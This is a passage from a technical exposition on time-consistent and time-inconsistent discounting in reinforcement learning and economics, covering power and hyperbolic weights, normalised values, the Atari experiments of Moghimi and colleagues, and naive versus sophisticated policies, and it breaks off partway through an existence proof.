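Power discounting gives time step t the weight t^(−β). With β = 2, the first weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step. At age 1 the two rewards are worth 1 and 1.5/4 = 0.375, so it takes the 1. At age 10 they are worth 1/100 = 0.0100 and 1.5/121 ≈ 0.0124, so it waits. The agent takes the 1 at ages 1 to 4 and waits from age 5 on.

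The agent hasn't changed its mind, because the first choice is between rewards at steps 1 and 2 and the second is between rewards at steps 10 and 11. At age 1 it already prefers a reward of 1.5 at step 11 to a reward of 1 at step 10, and it still does at age 10.

A sliding hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 and an exponent of 2 starts with the same weights, since 1/(1 + (t − 1))² = 1/t². It also plans to wait at step 10. But it restarts its list of weights at every step, and from age 7 on it prefers the reward of 1. The table gives the values of the two rewards, scaled so that the present step always has a weight of 1.

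| Age | Power: 1 at step 10 | Power: 1.5 at step 11 | Sliding: 1 at step 10 | Sliding: 1.5 at step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.360 | 0.446 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.240 | 1 | 0.375 |

For the power agent, the later reward is worth 1.24 times the earlier one at every age.

The agent also looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter shows this with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are close to 1/t² and easier to add up. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so the weights from step k onwards sum to exactly 1/k. Those from step 2k onwards sum to half of that, and those from step 100k onwards sum to 1% of it. An agent aged k therefore covers half of its remaining weight by looking k steps ahead, and 99% by looking 99k steps ahead. For other values of β, half the weight lies within about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)k steps,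 which is 3k for β = 1.5 and 0.41k for β = 3.

Hutter likes this property because the designer doesn't have to choose a timescale in advance. He adds that people aged k seldom seem to plan more than k years ahead.

Calendar lists can make foresight grow at almost any rate. The table compares five of them, using examples from Hutter and from Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. (The thesis's formula for the third list leaves out a factor of 2, which the table restores.)

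| Weight at step t | Steps covering half the remaining weight | At age 100 | At age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 before step 20,000, then 0 | (20,000 − k)/2 | 9,950 | 5,000 |
| 0.95^t | constant | 14 | 14 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 1.4√k | 14 | 139 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | about k² | 10,000 | 100 million |

Growing foresight matters most to an agent that has to learn, because a geometric agent may stop experimenting too early. With the geometric factor 0.95, the present reward makes up 5% of the remaining weight at every age. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), its share at age k is 1/(k+1), or about 0.1% at age 1,000, so an older agent sacrifices a smaller share of the remaining weight when it gives up the present reward to experiment. According to Hutter, an agent with these weights eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start, with slot machines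 and in other settings where no mistake is permanent. He also points out that for every fixed horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. For example, five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

An agent with power discounting doesn't postpone forever, although its horizon grows. In the environment where an offer is worth t/(t+1) at step t, accepting it then has a discounted value of t^(1−β)/(t+1). This value falls with each step, so the agent accepts at once, whatever its age.

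### Dividing by the remaining weight

The weights in a calendar list usually shrink towards zero, and so do the values an agent calculates as it ages. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), nothing an agent does at age 1,000 can change its value by more than 0.001. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, but it makes any theorem about learning trivial, because every agent's value would get ever closer to the best possible value, however badly the agent acted.

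Work on universal agents, which are theoretical agents meant to succeed in almost any environment, therefore divides the value by the weight that remains:

V_k = (w_k r_k + w_{k+1} r_{k+1} + w_{k+2} r_{k+2} + …) / Γ_k

where Γ_k = w_k + w_{k+1} + w_{k+2} + …. This normalised value is a weighted average of the rewards to come, so it lies between 0 and 1 at every age. Dividing by Γ_k only rescales each self's weights, so the agent stays consistent.

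Hutter studied when an agent's normalised value converges to its long-run average reward. Suppose the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever, so that the average tends to 1/2. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the normalised value is 0.526 before each 1 and 0.474 before each 0, so it never converges. If the runs get steadily longer (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average still tends to 1/2, but the geometric value eventually swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs become much longer than the agent's foresight. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent's foresight grows quickly enough to cover many runs at once, and the normalised value tends to 1/2.

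Hutter proved that if the average reward and the normalised value both have limits, those limits are equal. This holds for any rewards and for any discount whose weights never rise and have a finite sum. For power discounts, whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, one limit exists exactly when the other does.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the quality of a policy by the expected normalised value. The value at one step follows from the value at the next:

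V_k = (w_k/Γ_k) × (reward now) + (Γ_{k+1}/Γ_k) × V_{k+1}

For a given action and observation, geometric discounting always gives the present reward a share 1 − γ of the weight and later rewards a share γ. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the shares at step k are 1/(k+1) and k/(k+1), so the present reward gets a tenth of the weight at step 9 and a hundredth at step 99. The thesis also proves that two policies that act alike from step k through step m − 1 differ in value by at most Γ_m/Γ_k.

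Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, apply the normalised value to an agent called AIQI. Unlike Hutter's AIXI, which predicts what the environment will do and plans ahead, AIQI has no model of the environment. It directly predicts the normalised sum of the next H rewards for each action, using the sums that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for suitable settings, AIQI's normalised value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best possible value. The main assumption is that the correct predictor is among those the agent considers.

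The main proof for AIQI uses geometric weights. An appendix extends it to other weights w_t that depend on calendar time, provided the ratio w_{t+1}/w_t eventually stays below some number λ < 1. Power discounting doesn't meet this condition, because its ratio tends to 1. The proof needs a single horizon H that covers nearly all the remaining weight at every age. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon needed to cover 99% grows from 99,000 steps at age 1,000 to 990,000 at age 10,000. AIQI would also have to wait that long to see the outcome of an action before learning from it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a model-free agent whose horizon grows with age, though it doesn't show that such an agent must fail.

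### A hyperbola that doesn't restart

Hyperbolic weights can arise from an ordinary belief about danger. Count time from 0, and suppose an agent survives each step with probability p, the same at every step, and cares about nothing after its death. If it knew p, it would give a reward at time t the weight p^t, which is geometric. Suppose instead that it doesn't know p and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its weight for time t is then the average of p^t over all these values:

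∫_0^1 p^t dp = 1/(t + 1)

This is the hyperbola 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … with κ = 1.

Now suppose that the agent is still alive at time k. High values of p make this more likely than low ones, so by Bayes' rule it no longer considers them all equally probable. Its probability density for p is now (k + 1)p^k. The chance of surviving the remaining t − k steps is p^(t−k), so the new weight for time t is

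∫_0^1 p^(t−k) (k + 1) p^k dp = (k + 1)/(t + 1)

This is the weight at time 0 multiplied by k + 1, a factor that doesn't depend on t, so the agent satisfies the condition for consistency. It becomes more patient as it ages, since every step it survives is evidence that the danger is small.

A sliding hyperbolic agent restarts its discount curve at every step, as if it had learned nothing from surviving so far. Suppose this agent and one that does learn from its survival each choose between a reward of 1 at time 9 and a reward of 1.5 at time 10. At time 0, both agents value these rewards at 0.100 and 0.136, so they plan to wait for the larger one. At time 9, the agent that has learned from its survival values them at 1 and 1.36 and still waits, but the sliding agent values them at 1 and 0.75 and takes the smaller reward.

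Other values of κ come from other initial beliefs. If the initial density for p is a p^(a−1), the weight for time t is a/(a + t), which is hyperbolic with κ = 1/a. After the agent survives k steps, the weight becomes (a + k)/(a + t). Measured from the present, this is still hyperbolic, but with κ = 1/(a + k), so the discount curve gets flatter as the agent ages.

No fixed belief of this kind can justify restarting the discount curve at each step. An agent that learns only that it has survived to step k gives step t the weight S(t)/S(k), as in Burness's work on uncertain lifespans. Unless S is geometric, these weights depend on more than the delay t − k. If a new p were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step, the chance of surviving t steps would be (1/2)^t, which is also geometric.

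### Hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action. The usual methods rely on geometric discounting, which makes the value of a situation equal to the present reward plus γ times the value of the next, with the same value function for both. Hyperbolic discounting has no such rule, but a hyperbola is an average of geometric curves, so a policy's hyperbolic value is the same average of its geometric values.

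Fedus and colleagues used this fact in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). In their method, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* by Moghimi, Coache and Ku describes it, a network learns values for several geometric factors γ_1, γ_2, …, γ_n at once. The agent adds these values up with fixed weights c_1, c_2, …, c_n and takes the action with the highest total. Because the c_i never change, the discount curve starts again at every step. The agent is therefore a sliding hyperbolic agent, and its policy need not be the best one for any single list of weights.

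Moghimi and colleagues also report that Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl objected to this in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). A policy that depends only on the current situation must make the same choice whenever the situation recurs. It can't take $1 on day 0 over $1.10 on day 1 but turn down $1 on day 365 for $1.10 on day 366, as the calendar hyperbola with κ = 1 per day requires. Moghimi and colleagues call this pattern a preference reversal, but the two choices involve different pairs of dates, so an agent can plan both from the start and never change its mind.

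They correct the method by letting the weights change. At time t, the weight on the value function for γ_i is

c_i γ_i^t / (c_1 γ_1^t + c_2 γ_2^t + … + c_n γ_n^t)

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. If c_i is the initial probability that γ_i is the true chance of surviving a step, the formula gives the probability of γ_i after the agent has survived t steps. For example, if two factors, 0.5 and 0.9, start with equal weights, the weight on 0.9 rises to 64% after one step and 95% after five. Millner and Heal's consistent planner shifts weight towards the more patient of two people in the same way.

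The corrected agent can still be impatient. In a simulated savings problem, Moghimi and colleagues gave an agent 100 to invest over 30 periods. It could buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another, worth twice as much, for 150 at the end. With a calendar hyperbola and κ = 0.05, the agent bought the early goal in 43.8% of runs and the late one in 58.7%. With a geometric factor of 0.99, the figures were 27.5% and 69.8%. The hyperbola gives the last period 70% of the weight of the middle one, and the geometric discount gives it 86%. These weights led the hyperbolic agent to buy the early goal more often, and it would have endorsed the same policy at the start.

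### The Atari experiment

Moghimi and colleagues tested the correction on 50 Atari 2600 video games, leaving out a few that are especially hard to learn. They compared two agents that learned values for the same ten geometric discount factors, chosen to approximate a hyperbola with κ = 0.05. One agent kept the initial weights at every step, as Fedus and colleagues had done, and the other updated them. Each agent trained on every game three times from different random starts, for 40 million frames per run, a fifth of the usual amount.

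The updating agent also received the time as an input, which could have helped it regardless of its discount, so the experiment included a control that received the time but kept the fixed weights. Two further agents used geometric discounting and did not receive the time. One learned with a single discount factor of 0.99, and the other learned all ten value functions but chose its actions using the one with the largest factor.

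| Compared with | Games in which the updating agent did better | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no clock | 39 of 50 | 39.89% | 18.14% |
| Fixed weights, with clock | 33 of 50 | 15.73% | 8.02% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | not reported | 51.3% |
| Largest of the ten factors | 36 of 50 | not reported | 17.0% |

The comparison with the clock-equipped control is the fairest test of the weights, and it shows less than half the gain of the main comparison. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time. Each game had only three runs, so the results for single games are less certain than the overall pattern.

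Moghimi and colleagues attribute the gain over this control to time consistency, but updating the weights also makes the agent more patient. With κ = 0.05, a restarted hyperbola always halves the value of a reward 20 steps away. If the hyperbola instead continues from the start of the game, the reward that loses half its value is 120 steps away after 100 steps of play and 1,020 steps away after 1,000, though the approximation with ten factors levels off sooner. The scores appear to be plain totals of the rewards in a game, which count late points as much as early ones, so a more patient agent has an advantage even if consistency doesn't help.

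The agent with the largest factor was patient from the start and still did worse in most games, which is some evidence against this explanation. But it had no clock, so a very patient agent with a clock and fixed weights would be a better test.

### The need for a clock and a starting date

With geometric weights, an agent that can see the full state of its environment needs no clock. The best action in a given state is the same at every time, so one value function is enough and everything the agent learns about a state stays useful. With any other calendar list, the time matters, so the agent needs a value function Q_t for every time t:

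Q_t(s, a) = reward + (w_{t+1}/w_t) × (the best value of Q_{t+1} in the next state)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the right-hand side averages over what may happen next. A practical system therefore has to learn how values vary with both time and state.

Hyperbolic weights also cause a problem in tasks without an end, because the ratio w_{t+1}/w_t tends to 1 and the standard method for such tasks needs it to stay below some number less than 1. Moghimi and colleagues propose capping the ratio. With κ = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the curve is hyperbolic for about the first 100 steps and geometric afterwards. The agent remains consistent because the cap changes the single list of weights that all its selves share.

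The starting date also needs a justification. Moving the start of a geometric list multiplies all its weights by the same number and changes no choice, but moving the start of a power or hyperbolic list changes the ratios between its weights. For example, if two power agents with β = 2 start at steps 1 and 10, and each can choose between a reward of 1 at step 10 and 1.5 at step 11, the first waits and the second takes the 1. The two agents disagree even though each is time-consistent. An engineer who reset an agent's clock after a restart would therefore cause the kind of reversal that the calendar list was meant to prevent.

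Some tasks have a natural starting date, such as the start of a video game or, in the survival example, the moment to which the agent's initial belief about p applies. For a robot that runs for years, the designer could choose the day it was built, the end of its training or its first day at work, and each choice leads to different behaviour.

### Does the first self rule the others?

One may object that this imposes the first self's preferences on all the later ones, since the whole calendar list is the first self's discount vector. It isn't obvious why an agent at step 1,000 should use the weights that were in force at step 1 when it could discount from its own present. Moghimi and colleagues themselves describe their solution as the best plan for an agent that commits itself in advance.

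The objection holds for an agent that discounts with a sliding hyperbola and is bound to its first plan, because its later selves would prefer to do something else but must follow that plan. In an agent with a consistent discount matrix, no self is overruled. The self at step 1,000 acts only on its own discount vector. That vector is proportional to the first self's over all remaining steps, so both selves prefer the same policies for those steps.

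The condition is also symmetric. If d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for every step from k on, then d^1_t = d^k_t/α_k for the same steps, so we could equally say that the first self defers to the later one. Lattimore and Hutter state their theorem in terms of the first self because only that self has every step still ahead of it. Later selves also don't have to copy the first self's weights. In the survival example, each self works out its weights from its own evidence, and Bayes' rule ensures that they agree with the first self's.

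This reply works best for artificial agents, whose designers choose the weights of every self. If people's later selves discount from their own present, writing down a calendar list won't change what those selves want, and holding them to it would mean overruling them. The reply also leaves open which list to choose, just as the choice of γ is open for a geometric agent, but the designer of a non-geometric agent must also choose a starting date.

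## Naive and sophisticated policies compared

When an agent's selves disagree about the future, a naive agent expects its later selves to follow its present plan, while a sophisticated one predicts what they will actually do. Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated agent's problem as a game with one player for each time step. The player at step k chooses only the action at that step, but judges the whole reward sequence r_1, r_2, r_3, … by its own discount vector:

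d^k_1 r_1 + d^k_2 r_2 + d^k_3 r_3 + …

Only the rewards still to come can affect its choice.

### Three policies in one environment

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a safe reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent gives rewards at the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

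| Route | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self, from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Short | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Long | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The committed plan is the long route, worth 9 to the first self. A naive agent sets out on this route, but at step 2 it prefers the short one, which leaves the first self with a value of 5. A sophisticated first self foresees this. Since continuing would really bring 5 and not 9, it takes the safe reward for a value of 8. The naive policy has a regret of 4, while the sophisticated policy falls only 1 short of the committed plan. (The published comparison for the second self contains a misprint. It compares the second self's value for the short route with the first self's value for the long one, and both are 9.)

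These weights and rewards exceed the general setting's limit of 1, but rescaling fixes this without changing any comparison. Dividing the first self's weights by 2, the second self's by 3 and all rewards by 4 turns the first self's values of 9, 8 and 5 into 1.125, 1 and 0.625.

The two kinds of agent also respond differently when an option disappears. Without the long route, the naive first self would compare 8 with 5 and take the safe reward. It would gain from losing an option it would never have used. The sophisticated agent would behave as before, because it already knew that it wouldn't take the long route. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, use this difference to test for sophistication. An agent predicts its own behaviour correctly if removing options it won't choose later never changes how it ranks the situations it could enter now.

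### Equilibrium after every history

A sophisticated policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game. In Lattimore and Hutter's definition, a policy π is such an equilibrium if, for every step t and every history h before it,

V^π_{d^t}(h) ≥ V^π̃_{d^t}(h)

for every policy π̃ that differs from π only at step t. The definition considers only single-step changes because the self at step t controls no other action.

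The condition must hold after every history, including those that the agent never reaches under π. To see why, suppose the short route's reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The second self now values the short route at 3 and the long one at 6, so it would take the long one. The first self has no reason to depart from the policy "take the safe reward, but if step 2 comes with the choice still open, take the short route", because continuing would bring it only 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 8. The second self never acts under this policy, but the policy is still unreasonable because it relies on a choice that the second self would reject. The definition rules it out by applying the condition at step 2 as well. In the equilibrium of this changed environment, the agent continues and takes the long route, which the first self values at 9.

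Backward induction finds an equilibrium in any environment with a last step. The self at the last step has no later selves to predict, so it takes the best action by its own weights after each possible history. The self before it treats those actions as fixed when choosing its own, and so on back to step 1. Environments without a last step need a different argument, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that every admissible environment has at least one equilibrium.

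### What each agent has to know

At each step, a naive agent needs only its current discount vector and needn't know that the vector will change. A sophisticated agent must know the vectors of all its later selves. It must also know how those selves will reason, because the second self's action may depend on what it expects the third to do.

A rough idea of the later weights may be no better than none. In the original example, the second self would take the long route if it gave step 3 at least two-thirds as much weight as step 2. This ratio is 2 for the first self and 1/3 for the second. A first self that expected the ratio to fall to 0.7 would foresee most of the change but still set out on the long route and end up with 5. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) mentions people like this, who know that they will be impatient later but underestimate how much.

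### Paying to bind later selves

The sophisticated first self would do better still if it could force the second self to take the long route, which would raise the first self's value from 8 to 9. Since the first self gives step 1 a weight of 2, it would give up as much as half a unit of reward at that step for this power. The game can represent binding a later self without an extra rule, as an action that leads to histories in which that self has only one option.

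Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and pours the alcohol away in the morning. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. A naive agent wouldn't pay for such an arrangement because it expects to keep to its plan, nor would a time-consistent agent, which will in fact keep to it. Researchers therefore often take a willingness to pay for commitment as a sign that people are inconsistent and know it.

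Gul and Pesendorfer offer another explanation for commitment. Suppose a consumer buys an asset that can't be sold for a year, to avoid spending the money now. On Strotz's account, the purchase benefits the earlier self but harms the later one, who would have liked to spend the money. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, both selves may prefer the locked asset, because having the money at hand creates a temptation that would take too much effort to resist. The consumer's preferences then never change, and the purchase makes every self better off. Both explanations fit the same choices, so buying the locked asset doesn't prove that the selves disagree.

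Strotz's explanation for why people don't commit themselves more often was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. The committed plan doesn't sacrifice this flexibility, because it specifies an action for every possible observation. Real commitments are usually cruder. For instance, a locked savings account stays locked even if its owner needs the money for an urgent repair.

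### When the selves agree

If the discount matrix is time-consistent, each self gets the same value from the committed plan, the naive policy and every sophisticated policy. For the naive policy, this follows from the bound on regret.

Lattimore and Hutter call the proof for sophisticated policies trivial, because all the selves have the same preferences. A short argument also rules out a better policy that could be reached only if several selves changed their actions together. Suppose π is an equilibrium and another policy σ is better by 0.1. In an admissible environment, σ's expected reward from some step n onward is less than 0.1. An agent that follows σ before step n and π from then on therefore does better than one that always follows π. Now replace σ's action at step n − 1 with π's. Both versions follow π afterwards, so they differ only at that step, and because π is an equilibrium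 the replacement can't lower the value. Repeating this at each earlier step leaves π itself, which must then be at least as good as the policy that switches at step n. This contradicts the assumption that σ was better.

The restriction to admissible environments matters for the naive policy too. In one environment that isn't admissible, an agent that doesn't discount can collect a single reward of 1 at any step. Waiting one more step is always as good as collecting the reward now, so a naive agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never collects it.

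### Sophisticated play is not discounting in disguise

Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which no list of discount weights would make an ordinary discounter behave like a sophisticated agent. At step 1 the agent has no real choice and gets no reward, and chance sends it into one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch repeats the earlier example one step later, but in the second branch the short route gives a reward of 1 instead of 3 on its second step.

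| Route | Rewards at steps 2 to 4, first branch | Rewards at steps 2 to 4, second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Short | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Long | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |

The self at step 2 gives steps 2 to 4 weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the self at step 3 gives steps 3 and 4 weights of 3 and 1. In the first branch, the self at step 3 would take the short route, so the self at step 2 takes the safe 4. In the second branch, the self at step 3 prefers the long route, by 6 to 3. The self at step 2 can therefore rely on it to take that route, and continues for a value of 9.

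The safe and long routes bring the same rewards in both branches. An agent with a single discount vector, giving the three steps weights w_2, w_3 and w_4, therefore values the safe route at 4w_2 and the long route at w_2 + w_3 + 3w_4 in both. If it strictly prefers the safe route in the first branch, it can't choose the long route in the second. The sophisticated agent strictly prefers the safe route in the first branch but chooses the long route in the second, because the short route changes between them. The self at step 2 would never plan to take the short route, which matters to it only because the next self might take it.

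According to the published theorem, the sophisticated policy differs from the optimal policy for every discount vector, but the proof does not account for ties. With weights proportional to 3, 3 and 2, the safe and long routes are both worth 12 in each branch, as is the short route in the first branch, so the sophisticated policy is one of several optimal policies. The first self in the example is a simpler exception, because it gives weight only to step 1, where there is no reward, and every policy is therefore optimal for it.

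The theorem therefore holds for strict preferences, and a small change to the environment makes it hold more generally. If the safe reward in the second branch is 4.1, the self at step 2 values it at 8.2 and still continues. A single discount vector can make both choices optimal only if the long route is worth at most 4w_2 and at least 4.1w_2. This requires w_2 to be zero, and then w_3 and w_4 must be zero as well. So the sophisticated agent's choices are not optimal under any discount vector that gives weight to any of these steps.

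The economist Peter Hammond found something similar in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). He calls an agent incoherent if, for example, its choices don't correspond to any preference relation. According to the paper's abstract, naive and sophisticated choices are coherent under special assumptions only when they coincide.

### From Strotz to the game among selves

Strotz already regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared the problem to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the oldest brother divides the income, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Whoever is in charge cares about all the brothers but has favourites. He can put the estate in a trust that nobody can alter, or he can give his favourites extra now, knowing that his successor will treat them worse.

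But Strotz's mathematical solution for a consumer who foresees the conflict was wrong. He let each self decide how to spread its consumption over a very short interval, but fixed the total for the interval in advance. As the interval shrinks, only the rate at which the discount function falls at a delay of zero matters. He concluded that such a consumer behaves like a geometric discounter whose weights fall at that rate. However, a self that can't change its total consumption can't decide how much to leave to its successors, which is the main decision in a savings problem. In a footnote, he mentioned a version in which each self chooses only its own period's consumption, as in Lattimore and Hutter's game, but thought it more complex and less fruitful.

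In *Consistent Planning* (1968), Robert Pollak pointed out the error. According to Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007), this led to a long debate about what counts as an equilibrium among selves, and the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from Pollak too. In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated each decision period as a separate player and looked for Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

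Pollak also found a case in which foresight makes no difference. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and a consumer has 100 to spend over three periods with sliding weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32. The naive consumer spends 100/1.72 ≈ 58.1 in the first period and plans to spend 23.3 and 18.6 in the other two, but changes the plan in the second period and spends 29.9 and 12.0 instead. The sophisticated consumer knows that the second self will spend 1/1.4 of whatever it receives. With logarithms, this knowledge changes the value of saving only by a constant, so the first self still spends 58.1 and later spending is also the same. A consistent consumer with calendar weights of about 1, 0.51 and 0.21 would spend the same amounts. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call such behaviour "effectively consistent" and give two conditions under which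 it occurs.

When satisfaction is not logarithmic, the two consumers save different amounts. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends Pollak's result to arbitrary discount functions over a finite life. The sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one if satisfaction levels off faster than a logarithm, and a smaller share if it levels off more slowly. For instance, if satisfaction is the square root of consumption and the weights stay the same, the naive consumer saves 20.8 of the 100 in the first period and the sophisticated one saves 19.4. A consumer who expects a later self to overspend has less reason to leave it money but more reason to make up for the poverty that will follow. These two effects cancel out when satisfaction is logarithmic.

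Applied economists later came to assume sophistication by default. Tyson complains that it became standard practice "simply by being described as such". The papers economists cited for it were about how a sophisticated agent would behave, not whether real people are sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people show a mixture of sophistication and naivety. Some join savings clubs or check into clinics to control their later selves, but people also keep predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today.

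### When foresight makes things worse

In the example with the safe reward, foresight helps the first self, and Lattimore and Hutter expect that it may greatly reduce regret when a discount matrix is very inconsistent. But foresight can also do harm, as in an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. Someone has a coupon to see one film in the next four weeks. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person gives the present week a weight of 1 and every later week a weight of 1/2, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with b = 1/2 and γ = 1.

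A naive person skips the first film because its value, 3, is less than half of 13, and skips the second for the same reason. In the third week, the choice is between 8 now and 13 a week later, which is discounted to 13/2 = 6.5, so the person uses the coupon on the film worth 8.

A sophisticated person reasons backwards. The third self will take the 8, so the second self compares 5 now with 8/2 = 4 for waiting and would take the 5. The first self then compares 3 now with 5/2 = 2.5 and uses the coupon on the worst film. By the first self's weights, the committed plan is worth 6.5, the naive policy 4 and the sophisticated policy 3, so foresight increases the loss relative to the committed plan from 2.5 to 3.5.

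The opposite happens if the person has to skip one of the four films to write a report whose reward comes later and doesn't depend on when they write it. The naive person prefers each week to wait another week, and so misses the film worth 13. The sophisticated person knows they would put it off in the third week, so they write the report in the second and miss the film worth 5. An agent that gave all four weeks equal weight would write it in the first week.

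| Agent | Film seen with the coupon | Film missed for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 13 | 3 |
| Naive | 8 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | 3 | 5 |

In both cases, the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the sophisticated person never acts later in their model, where a person must do something exactly once. A naive person overestimates what waiting will bring, because they expect their later selves to behave well. This overestimate harms them when they are tempted to put off a cost, but helps them when they are tempted to take a reward too soon.

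Foresight can even make someone act earlier than a person without present bias would. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, but writing it means missing sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. A person without present bias writes it on Saturday, for a net value of 18 − 8 = 10. A sophisticated person with b = 1/2 knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

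A slight bias can cause a large loss. Suppose an agent can take one reward at any of 25 steps, the reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% per step, and the agent weights rewards at every later step by 0.9. A naive agent waits until step 24 and gets about 8.95, close to the maximum of 9.85. But at any step, the next reward is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the present one. The self at step 24 will therefore take its reward, so the self at step 23 does better to take its own, and so on back to step 1, where the sophisticated agent takes 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a slight bias can severely harm only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate and limited in size, and only naive people when costs are immediate.

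### Does rationality require equilibrium play?

Lattimore and Hutter call the sophisticated policy "arguably rational" but add that it isn't always clear, philosophically, that agents should play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The film example gives one reason for doubt. If each self counts only the rewards still ahead of it, the first and second selves value the naive outcome at 4 each and the third at 8. They value the sophisticated outcome at 3, 0 and 0. The fourth self gets nothing either way, so no self prefers the sophisticated outcome and three strictly prefer the naive one. Sophisticated selves still can't reach the naive outcome, because if the first self waited, the second would take 5 at once rather than wait for the third self's film, which the second values at only 4.

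Backward induction also assumes that later selves will follow the theory even after an earlier self has departed from it. A second self that still has the coupon knows that the first self did not do what the theory predicted, so it may doubt that the third self will. If it expects the third self to wait for the film worth 13, waiting is worth 6.5 to it, and it should wait too. This objection is weaker for an artificial agent that computes its equilibrium correctly, since such an agent would reach this position only by accident.

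A further objection is that the selves in the game treat one another as opponents. Sáez-Martí and Weibull argue that a rational, forward-looking agent should respect the preferences of its future selves. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, the sophisticated first self takes the safe reward and leaves the second self with nothing, although the second self could have had a value of 9. A first self that cared enough about this would continue and let the second self take the short route. But the discount matrix doesn't determine how much it should care, because each self's weights can be rescaled freely and so the two selves' values have no common scale. Strotz saw the same difficulty in deciding which self's wishes should count, and compared it to the old problem of weighing one person's satisfaction against another's.

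## Whether a sophisticated policy exists, is unique and can be computed

A sophisticated agent can find its policy by backward induction if the environment has a last step. Without one, the agent has infinitely many selves and no last self to start from, so it isn't obvious that any policy suits them all.

A sophisticated policy doesn't always exist. For example, none exists for an agent that doesn't discount and faces the improving offer, which pays k/(k+1) if the agent accepts it at step k. A policy here is a list of the steps at which the agent would accept if it still could. If the list is infinite, the self at each listed step would rather wait for the next one, which pays more. If the list is finite or empty, the selves after any listed steps get nothing by waiting, so they would rather accept. Therefore no list is an equilibrium. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem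 that every admissible environment has an equilibrium, because this environment isn't admissible for an agent that doesn't discount.

### The existence proof

Lattimore and Hutter begin the proof by defining, for each n, a changed environment in which every reward after step n is zero. The selves after step n are then indifferent among all actions, so backward induction from step n gives an equilibrium π_n of the changed environment.

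The next step is to find a limit for a subsequence of π_1, π_2, π_3, …. The distance between two policies is e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they act differently after some history, so policies are close if they first differ at a late step. There are finitely many actions and observations, so there are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, and infinitely many of the π_n must act alike there. Of these, infinitely many also act alike at step 2 after every possible history, and so on for each later step. Picking one policy at each stage gives a subsequence whose policies agree with a limit policy π for more and more steps. In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, the space of policies is compact.

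It remains to show that π is an equilibrium of the original environment. Suppose it isn't. Then after some history h, the self at some step t could gain an amount g > 0 by changing only its own action. Because the environment is admissible, there is a step m from which no policy can expect to collect as much as g/2, by this self's weights. More than g/2 of the gain must therefore come from rewards before step m.

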